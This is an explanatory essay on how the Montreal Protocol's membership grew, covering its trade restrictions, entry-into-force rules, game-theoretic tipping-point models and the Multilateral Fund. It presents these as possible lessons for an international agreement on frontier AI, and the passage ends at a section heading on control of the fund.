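# How the Montreal Protocol grew from a small core to every country, and what an AI agreement could borrow

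## The treaty and its growth from 46 signatories to 198 parties

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is an international treaty that limits the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Governments adopted it in Montreal on 16 September 1987. Forty-five states and the European Community signed it. It now has 198 parties that have formally bound themselves to it, made up of the European Union and 197 states, including every member of the United Nations. In November 2026 Meg Seki, head of the UN office that serves the treaty, the Ozone Secretariat, told the parties that they had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

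There are several competing explanations for why almost two hundred governments joined a treaty that required them to give up useful chemicals. The answer matters to anyone who hopes to build a similar agreement from a small start, including one on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time).

### The chemicals and the 1985 convention

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. In the 1980s, people used them to cool refrigerators and air conditioners, propel sprays from cans, make plastic foam and clean electronic parts. Halons, related compounds that contain bromine, were used to put out fires in ships, aircraft and other places where water was unsuitable. Both are very stable, which made them convenient to handle. Brown Weiss (2009), in a note on the ozone treaties for the UN's library of international law, recalls that people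 thought CFCs were harmless.

CFC molecules are so stable that almost nothing near the ground breaks them apart, so they drift upward for years until they reach the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light knocks off a chlorine atom. The chlorine takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and leaves ordinary oxygen behind (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂). When the resulting chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom, the chlorine comes free again (ClO + O → Cl + O₂) and can react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can repeat this cycle a great many times. Bromine from halons does similar damage, and rather more per atom. The ozone layer matters because it screens out ultraviolet radiation that harms the cells of people, animals and plants.

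The gases last so long that they spread through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne released in one country does the same damage as a tonne released in any other. The damage also continues long after production ends. In 1990 Mostafa Tolba, then head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), warned governments that the ozone hole over Antarctica would take 80 years to close even if all production stopped immediately, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990).

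The chemists Frank Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed the chlorine mechanism in 1974. The first treaty, the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, followed in March 1985. Its text, which the Czech Ministry of the Environment (2025) reprints, obliges governments in general terms to take "appropriate measures" against human activities that modify the ozone layer. In practice, according to the Turkish Directorate of Climate Change's *Vienna Convention*, governments agreed to cooperate on research, monitor the ozone layer and CFC production, and share information. No country had to cut anything by a set date, but the treaty provided a legal framework to which governments could attach a protocol with real limits. Two months after governments adopted the Convention, scientists of the British Antarctic Survey published their measurements of the ozone hole, and negotiators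 had limits ready within two and a half years.

### The 1987 bargain

The original text (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990) covers eight chemicals, five CFCs and three halons, which were the first "controlled substances". Each party had to hold its CFC consumption at the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and 50 per cent from July 1998. Halon consumption only had to be frozen, from 1992. Similar limits applied to production, but a producer could exceed them by 10 per cent of its 1986 output (15 per cent at the last step) to supply developing countries or to let parties concentrate manufacture in fewer plants. The cut to 50 per cent would take effect unless a two-thirds majority of the parties, accounting for two-thirds of the parties' consumption, voted to stop it.

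The treaty defines "consumption" as production plus imports minus exports, so a country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 10 and exports 30 consumes 80. Governments can calculate this from factory and customs records, without tracking who owns refrigerators. The treaty also weights each chemical by how much a tonne of it damages the ozone layer compared with a tonne of CFC-11. A tonne of CFC-113 counts as 0.8 tonnes, and a tonne of halon-1301 counts as 10. CFCs and halons have separate limits, so a country can use more of one CFC if it uses less of another, but it can't offset extra halon use by cutting CFCs.

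Subtracting exports from a country's consumption works among members because the importer counts every tonne the exporter subtracts. If the buyer is outside the treaty, no member counts the tonne. The drafters saw this problem, so they provided that from 1 January 1993, exports to non-parties would no longer reduce the exporter's consumption.

Two further articles dealt with countries that might hesitate to join. Article 5 let developing countries with low consumption per person delay the cuts by ten years. Article 4 required every party to ban imports of controlled substances from states outside the treaty, and from 1993 it also barred Article 5 countries from exporting to those states. The 1987 text let other parties export to states outside the treaty if they counted those tonnes as their own consumption, but in 1990 the parties agreed to extend the export ban to all members.

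Under Article 16, the Protocol would enter into force on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states or regional organisations had ratified it and together they represented at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled substances in 1986. The Vienna Convention also had to be in force, and the European Community's ratification could not be counted in addition to those of its member states. If these conditions were not met by that date, the Protocol would enter into force 90 days after they were.

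Eleven ratifications were easy to get, but the two-thirds share was harder. Small consumers could not bring the treaty into force on their own, and countries with more than a third of world consumption could have delayed it by not ratifying. The share requirement also protected large consumers from each other, since the United States or Japan could ratify early knowing that it would have no obligations until most of the market had ratified too. Both conditions were met by the scheduled date, according to a treaty-series footnote on the legal website Qanoon.om.

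### Signing, ratifying and changing the treaty

A state that signs a treaty declares its support and its intention to join. The limits bind it only once it ratifies, by depositing a formal document with the depositary, here the UN Secretary-General. A state that never signed can accede instead, which has the same legal effect but takes only one step, depositing the document. Anyone who joins the Protocol after it has entered into force becomes a party 90 days after the deposit.

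The treaty was open for signature for one year, until 15 September 1988. The number of signatories has therefore stayed at 46, and countries that had not signed could join only by accession (or, for the successors of dissolved states such as Yugoslavia, by succession). Comparing 46 signatories with 198 parties gives a fair impression of growth, but the two figures count different acts. Signing also did not predict joining especially well. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer*, which gives the dates for each party, lists Senegal as a first-day signatory that ratified only in May 1993, and Morocco as signing in January 1988 and ratifying in December 1995. Nigeria never signed, but acceded in October 1988, before the treaty was in force.

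Article 17 required a new party to meet immediately whatever obligations the original parties faced on the date it joined, though the delay for developing countries still applied. Article 18 ruled out reservations, which states sometimes use to exempt themselves from parts of a treaty.

Those obligations could also change after a country had joined. An *adjustment* changes the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers. The parties first try to reach consensus. If they could not, the 1987 text allowed two-thirds of the parties present to adopt an adjustment by vote, provided that they accounted for at least half of the parties' consumption. An adopted adjustment binds all parties, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the depositary sends out the text. For example, after the parties agreed a set of adjustments in December 1995, the depositary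 notice in the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1996) gave 5 August 1996 as the date when most of them would enter into force for all parties.

This is a strong power for a treaty to hold over sovereign states, and the parties used it quickly. A developed country that ratified in 1988 agreed to halve its CFC consumption by the end of the 1990s. By 1993, it faced a limit of zero from January 1996, except for uses the parties agreed were essential, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993).

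Parties use an *amendment* for larger changes, such as adding new chemicals or creating a fund. An amendment binds only the parties that ratify it, so even with universal membership of the Protocol, members do not all have the same duties. Amendments gained parties more slowly than the Protocol did. The London Amendment of 1990 had 65 ratifications by the end of July 1993, when the Protocol itself already had more than a hundred parties. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* shows that Angola, a party to the Protocol since 2000, accepted that amendment only in 2011. The most recent amendment, which governments agreed in Kigali in 2016, covers hydrofluorocarbons, substitutes for CFCs that do not deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate. It has 175 ratifications out of a possible 198, according to the Ozone Secretariat's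 *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

The London Amendment also changed the voting rule for adjustments. The 1987 rule required the majority to account for at least half of consumption, which gave larger consumers more influence. The amendment instead required separate majorities among the developing countries that qualify for the delay and among all other parties, so developing countries could block an adjustment as a group, however little they consumed.

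### Who joined, and when

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 16 September 1987 | 24 states and the European Community sign on the first day |
| 31 March 1988 | Mexico becomes the first country to ratify |
| 15 September 1988 | Signature closes with 46 signatories |
| 1 January 1989 | The Protocol enters into force; 29 states and the Community have ratified or acceded |
| June 1990 | About 60 parties at the time of the London meeting |
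| 14 June 1991 | China accedes |
| 19 June 1992 | India accedes |
| 16 September 2009 | Timor-Leste accedes and membership becomes universal |
| 2026 | 198 parties |

The Vienna Convention and the Protocol reached universal ratification together in 2009. The secretariat's archived page *Treaties and Decisions* describes them as the first treaties in UN history to do so. Only South Sudan, which was not yet a state at the time, and Palestine have joined since.

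Developing countries took part in the Montreal conference, so the documents do not support reading this table as the story of a rich countries' club that wrote its rules in private and let others in later. UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987), the official record of the conference, records that all states were invited. Fifty-five took part, including China and Brazil, and six more, including India, sent observers. An Egyptian served as one of the two vice-presidents and a Filipino as rapporteur, and the Egyptian delegate made a declaration on behalf of the developing countries about how they understood the text. The conference then passed a resolution urging every state to join, including those that had stayed away.

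Developing countries were also among the first to sign and ratify the treaty. Eight of the 24 states that signed on the opening day were developing countries: Egypt, Ghana, Kenya, Mexico, Panama, Senegal, Togo and Venezuela. Mexico ratified three weeks before the United States. Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and Uganda had deposited their documents by the end of 1988, so all five countries were among the first 30 to join. None of them could have known in 1988 that a fund to pay for compliance would exist, although the 1987 text promised in general terms to help developing countries with aid and technology.

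The early members stood out for their large share of the market. Tolba told the London meeting that the 60 parties at the time accounted for over 90 per cent of the production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals. This was a round figure from a speech, and the meeting report gives no calculation for it. But the treaty's entry into force on time offers some independent support, because it required the first 30 parties to represent at least two-thirds of 1986 consumption.

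### The countries outside

The treaty covered nine-tenths of the market, but by Tolba's count a hundred UN members were still outside it in June 1990, and two of them had over a third of the world's people. He did not name the two, but they can only have been China and India, which both sent delegations to London as non-parties.

These countries' future use of CFCs was a bigger worry than their use in 1990. They were industrialising, their populations wanted refrigerators, and CFCs were the familiar way to build them. The Protocol capped consumption in developing countries under Article 5 at 0.3 kilograms per person a year. At that level, a country of a billion people would use 300,000 tonnes a year, and a country outside the treaty had no cap. New factories in countries outside the treaty could also have supplied other non-members, or attracted production that the parties were closing down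 at home, a shift economists call leakage.

This mattered more as the treaty became stricter. The 1987 cuts would have let the parties keep using half their old volume. By 1990 Tolba was telling them that a freeze and a halving would not save the ozone layer, and they were negotiating a complete phase-out. If members stopped production, nearly all that remained would come from countries that had not joined or had more time to comply. Tolba argued that such countries needed incentives to "leapfrog the CFC phase", and that there could be no meaningful Protocol without full agreement on those incentives.

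China joined a year after that speech and India two years after it, and the rest followed over the next two decades. There are four main explanations for this growth. The first is that the trade restrictions cut outsiders off from more suppliers and customers as membership grew, until staying out cost more than joining. The second is money and technology, especially the Multilateral Fund, which the parties created in London so that richer members would pay the extra costs of compliance in developing countries. The third is the later deadlines, which allowed developing countries to join at once, keep using CFCs for years and switch when other countries had already developed the substitutes. The fourth is that treaty design mattered less because ozone depletion was an unusually easy problem, with few producers, substitutes within reach and a harm serious enough that rich countries had reason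 to act whatever the others did.

A government may well have joined for several of these reasons at once, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Negotiators of a new agreement can copy a trade clause, a fund or a delay, but they cannot choose how difficult their problem is.

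## The view that trade restrictions made staying outside too costly

A country that stays out of an ozone treaty keeps its cheap refrigerants and still benefits when the ozone layer recovers, while other governments bear the cost of giving up CFCs. Economists call this free riding, and it is the usual reason to expect such a treaty to stay small. Scott Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, credits the Montreal Protocol's success partly to an easier problem, but he names a trade restriction as the main incentive to join. Members stopped trading the chemicals, and products containing them, with non-members, so a country that kept its CFCs lost more of its market each time another country joined.

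### What Article 4 required

The drafters designed the trade ban in Article 4 to tighten in stages. The 1987 wording, reproduced in UNEP's *Article 4*, gave each party one year from the treaty's entry into force to ban imports of controlled substances from non-party countries, so the ban applied from 1 January 1990. After that, a CFC maker in a non-party country could not lawfully sell to any party.

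The export ban followed on 1 January 1993. It bound Article 5 countries under the 1987 text, and other parties once they ratified the London Amendment.

The parties also had until January 1992 to list products that contain the chemicals. Within a year of the list taking effect, every party that had not formally objected to it had to ban imports of those products from countries outside the protocol. This widened the threat considerably, because many more countries assemble refrigerators and air conditioners than make CFCs.

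The drafters also had in mind a broader restriction, on goods made with CFCs but not containing any, such as a circuit board that a factory had cleaned with CFC-113. The parties had until January 1994 to decide whether this was feasible. A customs officer can check what is in a refrigerator's cooling circuit, but a clean circuit board looks the same whatever cleaned it. *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett, 2009) reports that experts judged such a ban impracticable and that the parties never adopted it.

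Two less famous paragraphs dealt with outsiders' ability to make the chemicals themselves. Parties had to discourage exports of the relevant technology to non-parties, and they could not offer new subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance for exports of plants and equipment that would help non-parties produce controlled substances. Technology for recycling or replacing the chemicals was exempt. The duty to discourage technology exports was weak, but the rule on credits and guarantees was firm, and a country planning a new CFC plant might well have wanted foreign finance.

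Under Article 4, the parties could permit trade with a state that had not joined if they determined that it complied fully with the control measures and with Article 4 itself, and if it had submitted its data. Complying with Article 4 meant refusing trade with other non-members too, so the state could not resell their CFCs to members. The 1987 exemption covered only imports from the compliant state. The amended text published by UNEP also covers exports to it.

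The amended text also defines a "State not party" separately for each chemical. For example, a country that has joined the Protocol but has not accepted the controls on hydrofluorocarbons counts as an outsider for trade in those chemicals. Each new group of chemicals therefore comes with its own trade ban, which gives countries a reason to ratify the amendment that added the group.

### Leakage and the size of the group

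The trade ban limits leakage. If members cut production while their consumers still want CFCs, prices in member countries rise and factories outside the treaty can expand to supply those consumers. An import ban prevents this, and an export ban stops members' factories from supplying growing demand outside the treaty.

Trade restrictions also make membership worth more as the group grows. An outsider loses only ten trading partners when a treaty has ten members, but has few left when it has 150. *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, an Inside Climate News article built around Barrett's ideas, describes the refrigerant market shrinking for non-members until a critical mass of members all but forced the others to join.

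The numbers in this example are not real data on CFC trade. Suppose there are 100 equal countries, and trade between any two is worth 1 to each. Members and outsiders can trade only within their own group. Joining costs a country 41, net of what it gains from its own cuts. Let n be the number of other countries that have already joined.

- If the country joins, it trades with n members and pays the cost, so it gets n − 41.
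- If it stays out, it trades with the other outsiders and gets 99 − n.
- It therefore joins if n − 41 > 99 − n, which is the same as 2n − 99 > 41, or n > 70.

If 60 other countries have joined, a country gets a payoff of 19 from joining and 39 from staying out. If 80 have joined, it gets 39 from joining and 19 from staying out. The tipping point is 70, where both choices give 29. Below 70, members would rather leave and no outsider wants to join. Above it, every outsider wants to join, and each new member makes joining more attractive to the rest. The only stable outcomes are full membership and no membership at all.

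Now suppose somebody pays each joining country 40. The net cost falls to 1, the condition becomes 2n − 99 > 1, and the tipping point drops to 50. Lowering the tipping point by one country takes two units of payment, because each accession changes the balance by two, giving the next joiner one more partner inside and one fewer outside.

*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) gives the general rule. The tipping point is half the number of other countries, plus the cost of joining divided by twice a country's gain from free trade with one partner. In the example, that is 49.5 + 20.5 = 70. Even if joining were free, a country would not gain from it until about half the others had joined.

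The example also shows that a trade ban could push governments into a bad agreement just as effectively as into a good one. If every country joins, each gets 99 − 41 = 58, compared with 99 if there had never been a treaty. The countries are better off only if the protection each gets from the others' cuts is worth more than 41.

Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, argues that it would not necessarily be fair to threaten sanctions against countries that damage a shared environment but have little interest in protecting it. He thinks the Protocol largely solved this problem by paying for compliance costs. The payments left developing countries no worse off inside the treaty than they would have been outside it without sanctions, and the trade ban made staying out worse than joining.

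### Getting past the tipping point

The argument so far doesn't explain how the first 70 countries come to join. A government that thinks each of the others has an even chance of joining will expect about 50 to join, and with 50 members it does better outside. If every government reasons this way, the treaty never grows, even if they would all prefer full membership.

In *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, Barrett (1997) modelled countries that trade with each other and can also contribute to a global public good, which benefits every country whoever pays for it. He found that a credible threat of trade sanctions could sustain full cooperation, provided that the treaty also had a minimum-participation clause to coordinate governments. Under such a clause, the treaty binds nobody until enough countries have joined. A government can then ratify early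 without risk, because it owes nothing and loses no trade if too few others follow, and is better off inside if enough do. In the model every country joins, so the sanctions never restrict any trade. If the rules forbid the threat, countries supply too little of the public good.

The Protocol's conditions for entry into force, eleven ratifications and two-thirds of world consumption, were a clause of this type. Barrett and Dannenberg write that the minimum was set with reference to the tipping point, which may overstate how much theory guided the negotiators. Large consumers wanted the two-thirds rule for their own protection, and eleven countries is far from the tipping point in any model with equal countries. But real countries are not equal, and an outsider's losses depend on how much of the market has joined rather than how many countries have. A group with two-thirds of world consumption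 may have been close to the tipping point on its first day, even with only 30 members.

Barrett and Dannenberg also tested how people behave in such a game. They recruited 600 students at two German universities, put them in groups of five, and ran six versions of the game with 20 groups in each. In every round, each student handed in a red card to contribute to the public good or a black card to contribute nothing. The instructions never mentioned trade or public goods, and the students earned real money.

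Each group began with five rounds of a game in which trade did not depend on contributions. In this game, a black card always earned a player 3 tokens more than a red one, but all five players did better if everyone played red than if everyone played black. The group then voted on whether to switch to a linked game, in which contributors and non-contributors did not trade with each other. They played five rounds of whichever game won, then repeated the vote and the five rounds three more times.

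In the "High" versions, trade with each partner was worth 3 tokens, so in the linked game a player earned more by choosing a red card if at least three of the other four did the same. In the "Low" versions, trade was worth only 1 token per partner, and choosing red earned more only if all four others did.

They also varied how a group could link the games. Under the "unilateral" rule, a single vote in favour forced everyone into the linked game, and all players could then choose either card. Under the "multilateral" rule, linking needed three votes out of five in High and four in Low, and everyone who had voted for it had to play red. The multilateral rule is close to a treaty with a minimum-participation clause. The table gives the results after the final vote.

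| Version | Groups playing the linked game | Share of red cards in those groups | Average payoff in those groups (maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral, High | 80% | 94% | 21.7 (22) |
| Multilateral, High | 95% | 99% | 21.6 (22) |
| Unilateral, Low | 75% | 72% | 12.4 (14) |
| Multilateral, Low | 75% | 100% | 14.0 (14) |

Groups that kept the games separate did much worse. In the final phase, their share of red cards was between 17 and 36 per cent.

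The voting rule mattered most when the stakes in trade were low. All 20 groups in the unilateral Low version tried linking at some point, but fewer than half managed to cooperate. After 15 of the 18 failures under the unilateral rule, the group either kept failing or gave up on linking. Low groups under the multilateral rule were slower to link, with only 40 per cent doing so after the first vote, but once they linked they nearly always succeeded.

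The two remaining versions of the game required a majority vote but left players who had voted for linking free to play either card. Neither did better than the unilateral rule, which suggests that the improvement came from the binding commitment rather than from voting alone.

The experiment supports Barrett's account of how a treaty can use a trade threat without starting a trade war, but it is weaker evidence about whether this happened with CFCs. The players were equal, and the researchers picked payoffs at which linking could work. In their theory, a country won't join, however many others have, if its gain from free riding exceeds everything it gets from free trade. They also assume that outsiders retaliate, which makes joining less attractive than in William Nordhaus's better-known 2015 model of a "climate club", where outsiders agree beforehand not to.

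### Why outsiders could believe the threat

A trade sanction usually hurts the country that imposes it, which loses a supplier or a customer. The harsher the sanction, the more it hurts that country, and the less credible the threat to impose it. Barrett thinks the Protocol escaped this problem because of leakage, the movement of production to countries outside the agreement. Members that were closing their own CFC plants did not want the same production to reappear abroad, so cutting off trade with outsiders served their interests. He finds it ironic that leakage, which normally makes free riding worse, also gave members a motive to punish it.

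The ban's narrow scope must have helped too. It covered chemicals that members had already promised to cut back, so they gave up little by refusing to import them. Rabe (2026) notes that major American firms were already building expertise and securing patents in the next generation of chemicals, and saw an advantage in a treaty that combined trade restrictions with subsidies. A government that enforced the ban could count on support from firms like these.

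Barrett thinks the best sanction is one that nobody has to use. His example is the European Union's threat to retaliate against the steel tariffs that the United States imposed in 2002. After the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against the steel tariffs, the European Union prepared its own tariffs on products such as Florida citrus, which it chose with the next US presidential election in mind. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due. Barrett sees something similar in the 1990s, when Russia threatened not to comply with the Protocol. The other parties hinted that they would restrict trade, and he reports that the hint was enough.

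Barrett writes that the Protocol's trade restrictions "have not been imposed". Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with Article 4. The import ban was a legal duty from January 1990, when more than a hundred countries were still outside the Protocol, and it applied without any further decision by members. It is more plausible that few countries with much to lose stayed outside long enough to suffer serious harm.

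Barrett's theory predicts the lack of visible punishment, but so does the view that the ban hardly mattered. A government that joined because it feared the ban looks the same in the record as one that joined for the money or because it was worried about skin cancer. The order and timing of accessions therefore test the theory better than the number of sanctions does.

### Doubts about trade law

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the WTO has administered since 1995, requires members to treat similar goods from other members alike. Under Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, a party had to refuse CFCs from a GATT member that had not joined the protocol, even while accepting the same chemical from one that had. Barrett wrote in 2000 that this rather obviously violated the principle of non-discrimination, and he expected governments would eventually have to negotiate a settlement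 between trade rules and environmental treaties. The threat of trade restrictions would have been weaker if countries outside the protocol had expected to win a case against them.

One reasonable reply is that GATT allows measures that protect human, animal or plant life or health, or that conserve exhaustible natural resources, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily. The exemption for compliant non-parties helps meet that condition, because a country that controlled the chemicals could keep its trade without joining. Barrett and Dannenberg call the WTO's position ambiguous, but they read its past rulings as more favourable to restrictions that many countries have agreed on than to those that one country imposes alone. Barrett (2024) draws the same distinction on political grounds, warning that measures such as the European Union's application of its own rules to foreign production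 may only invite retaliation.

No country had brought a complaint against the trade restrictions by the time of Barrett's 2000 article. China could not have complained while it was outside the Protocol, because it was also outside GATT. India was a GATT member, but any government that complained would have had to defend its right to sell chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and would probably have waited years for a result. The question now matters little for CFCs, because every UN member has joined the Protocol. It could still arise for hydrofluorocarbons, because some parties have not ratified the Kigali Amendment.

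Because there has been no ruling, the Protocol is a weaker legal precedent than its admirers sometimes suggest, but people still build on it. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) proposes a club that borrows the Protocol's institutional structure and combines substantial penalties with a reward for joining.

### Who had something to lose

A more serious problem for the theory is that an import ban hurts sellers, and few of the countries outside sold these chemicals. By Tolba's figures, all the countries outside in June 1990 together accounted for less than a tenth of world production and consumption. UNEP's report of the London meeting lists Botswana, Burundi, Dominica and Swaziland among the non-party delegations, and it is very unlikely that any of them joined to protect its CFC exports.

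For these countries the export ban mattered more. Most of them had to import CFCs to keep their refrigerators running, and members made nearly all of the world's supply. As the remaining producers joined, Article 4 applied to them too, so a small importer that stayed outside could expect to run short. If it joined as an Article 5 country, it could keep buying for years under the later deadlines. Joining may therefore have been a very small burden, in which case even a modest trade threat would have been enough. This argument is stronger for countries that joined after the London meeting, because the original text still allowed developed countries to export to outsiders.

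The ban on products also affected countries that sold no CFCs. The Republic of Korea, another of the non-parties in London, exported refrigerators and cars, so a ban on products containing CFCs threatened far more of its trade than a ban on the chemicals did.

China and India are the hardest cases for this view because each had a home market large enough to support its own CFC industry, so losing foreign customers and suppliers would not have forced either to stop. When governments met in London, the import ban had been in effect for six months, and Tolba was still telling them that large outsiders needed incentives. UNEP's summary of the general statements made there also suggests that the ban was not enough. Developing countries brought up money, technology, debt and the effect of CFC quotas on investment, but the summary does not record anyone complaining about the trade ban. This evidence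 is only suggestive, because diplomats who are asking for money have a motive to keep quiet about what they fear.

The rules against financing new CFC plants partly answer Barrett, since even a self-sufficient country might want foreign equipment. Its manufacturers might also want to export products that contain CFCs. But the trade ban can still fall short. Suppose that in the earlier illustration, one of the 100 countries has a large home market and values trade with each partner at 0.4 instead of 1. Joining still costs it 41. Even when all 99 others are inside, staying out costs it only 0.4 × 99 = 39.6 in lost trade, so it never joins. If it receives a payment of 40, its net cost of joining falls to 1, and it joins as soon as 51 others are inside.

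In more elaborate models, too, the effect of a trade threat depends on how different the countries are. Eichner and Pethig (2015) simulated a climate agreement between two groups of countries with different demand for fuel and different damage from its use. Depending on the values assumed, threatening free riders with an embargo could be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive. In some cases the threat would have held a global agreement together, but members had no interest in carrying it out. Payments between members made the threat credible in some of those cases.

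## The view that money and technology brought developing countries in

The 1987 treaty promised developing countries help but did not fund it. The parties agreed to make substitutes and technology easier to obtain, and to facilitate aid, credits and guarantees. But no country had to contribute a particular sum, and no institution existed to collect or spend the money, so finance ministries could not have planned around these promises. Talbot's *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol* exaggerates slightly in saying that the treaty did not mention financial assistance.

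In London in June 1990, the parties changed this bargain by creating a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs and accepting a duty to pass on technology. Both of the large outsiders joined within two years, which supports the view that money was the main cause of the Protocol's growth.

### What developing countries objected to

The substitutes were expensive. According to Talbot, CFC-11 cost $0.50 a pound in 1987, and HFC-134a, a substitute refrigerant, was projected to cost $3 a pound in 1994. Factories would also need new equipment to use HFC-134a. China and India argued that industrialised countries had done most of the damage and should pay most of the cost of stopping it, according to Zhao and Ortolano in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*.

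Western companies were also developing the substitutes and would hold the patents. According to UNEP's report of the London meeting, one delegate complained that developed countries were writing laws to stop the transfer of ozone-destroying technology but said they could not guarantee the transfer of ozone-friendly technology. Talbot records that India, Malaysia and others made the complaint more sharply, accusing the United States of "economic imperialism". American firms had sold them CFC technology, and they now had to abandon it without any assurance of getting its replacement.

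Rich countries had their own reason to pay. Talbot cites an estimate that world CFC use would triple if the developing countries outside the treaty consumed CFCs at the rates of developed ones. The European Community's environment ministers supported a fund before the London meeting but had not settled how much to give. The United States held out, proposing at a preparatory meeting in Geneva in May 1990 to work through existing institutions such as the World Bank and to use existing money.

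On 15 June, twelve days before the parties met, White House chief of staff John Sununu, who had led the opposition to a fund, announced that the United States would support one. Talbot attributes the reversal partly to international pressure and partly to the proposal meeting conditions that President George H. W. Bush had set.

### The new Articles 10 and 10A

The new Article 10 in the Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* required the parties to set up a financial mechanism, including a Multilateral Fund, to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of Article 5 countries so that they could comply with the controls. An incremental cost is the extra cost a country bears by complying rather than carrying on as before. Because the costs had to be agreed, donors were not committed to paying whatever a country claimed.

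Contributions also had to be additional to other aid. This rule was meant to stop a donor from taking money out of a health programme and relabelling it as ozone money. It is hard to enforce because nobody can observe what a country's aid budget would have been without the fund.

Article 10A required each party to take "every practicable step" to ensure that the best available substitutes and related technologies reached Article 5 countries quickly and under "fair and most favourable conditions". Talbot reports that the phrase "every practicable step" disturbed India because it gave so little assurance that any transfer would happen. Talbot places the phrase in the 1987 treaty, but it matches Article 10A, so the Indian delegates were probably objecting to the draft in front of them. Their concern was reasonable, because the duty fell on governments while companies owned most of the technology.

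The amendment needed twenty ratifications and entered into force only on 10 August 1992. The parties did not want developing countries to wait that long, so in London they also set up an interim fund by a simple decision and could start paying for projects in 1991.

### What counts as an incremental cost

In London the parties adopted an "indicative list" of the costs the fund could pay. It follows the chemicals from the plant that makes them to the people who use them:

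- **Supplying substitutes:** converting chemical plants, closing them early or leaving them idle, building replacement capacity of the same size, and importing substitutes.
- **Manufacturing products:** converting factories, buying patents and designs, paying extra royalties, retraining workers, doing research, and meeting higher running costs.
- **Using products:** modifying or replacing equipment early, collecting and recycling the chemicals, and technical assistance to reduce use and leaks.

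The parties added principles to limit costs. A project should use the most cost-effective option, the fund should not pay for the same item twice, and cost calculations should account for any savings. The fund would cover higher running costs only for a transition period.

For example, suppose a factory that fills 100,000 refrigerators a year with 0.4 pounds of CFC each switches to HFC-134a. At the prices Talbot gives, $0.50 a pound for CFC and $3 a pound for HFC-134a, the new refrigerant costs an extra 100,000 × 0.4 × ($3 − $0.50) = $100,000 a year. The number of refrigerators and the amount of refrigerant in each are invented.

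| Item | Factory's spending | Incremental cost | Reason for any difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New filling machines and leak detectors | $700,000 | $500,000 | It was about to spend $200,000 on new machines anyway |
| Patent licence | $50,000 | $50,000 | |
| Retraining | $50,000 | $50,000 | |
| Second assembly line | $400,000 | $0 | This expands the business |
| Dearer refrigerant for two years | $200,000 | $160,000 | The new machines waste less, which saves $20,000 a year |
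| **Total** | **$1,400,000** | **$760,000** | |

A grant of $760,000 leaves the factory about as well off as it would have been without the treaty, until the third year, when it has to pay the higher refrigerant price itself. This weakens the view that money alone brought countries in, because a government that only breaks even needs another reason to join, such as the trade ban in Barrett's account.

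Recipients could gain more than the formula implies. Zhao and Ortolano describe how the office that managed China's fund projects acquired equipment, training, foreign travel and a say over who received grants. By 1999 it had more than 40 employees, when the whole national environment agency had about 200. These officials had a strong interest in making the treaty work. However, China set up the office in 1992, the year after it joined, so these benefits explain its later compliance better than its decision to join.

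### Money held back for new members

The parties set the interim fund at $160 million for 1991 to 1993, with up to $80 million more in that period "when more countries become Parties". They divided the cost using the UN scale of assessments, the formula for sharing the UN's own costs, and capped any one country's share at 25 per cent. Some delegations had preferred to base the shares on each country's consumption of the chemicals in 1986, which would have been closer to making polluters pay.

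The cap applied to the United States, which owed $13.3 million a year. Japan owed $7.1 million, the Soviet Union $6.3 million and West Germany $5.1 million. Because most developing countries paid nothing, the other payers' shares had to be almost a fifth above the UN scale. Without the cap, the United States would have owed about 28 per cent, or $15 million a year, so the cap saved it less than $2 million a year.

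Talbot reports that the extra $80 million depended on China and India joining, though the official text does not name the countries. The total American contribution would rise from $40 million to $60 million if both joined. In her speech to the meeting, Margaret Thatcher made a similar offer of at least $9 million from Britain, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined.

The parties used the reserve a year later. Meeting in Nairobi in June 1991, they welcomed China's announcement that it would accede and raised the fund to $200 million, as a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1991). The $40 million increase is half of the reserve and equals the amount Talbot gives as India's allocation, which suggests that the donors had planned equal sums for the two countries.

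Because donors held this money back until new countries joined, they did not pay for any that stayed out. The extra money also removed a reason for existing recipients to dislike the treaty's growth. If the fund had stayed at $160 million, every project in China would have left less for Mexico or Egypt.

The reserve was still small compared with the cost of converting industry. India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, said that retooling Indian industry might cost $600 million, fifteen times the $40 million allocated to India. Developing countries also pointed out that taxes on CFCs would raise $8 billion over five years, more than thirty times the fund's maximum size. Gandhi was bargaining and had good reason to choose a high figure. But even if the true cost was a quarter of her estimate, India's allocation could not have covered it, so India must have been counting on later payments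 or had other reasons to join.

In 1990, later payments were far from certain. One delegation from a country outside the treaty told the London meeting that the arrangement covered only three years and that agreement on technology was not assured. It said its government would still seriously consider joining.

### Who controls the money

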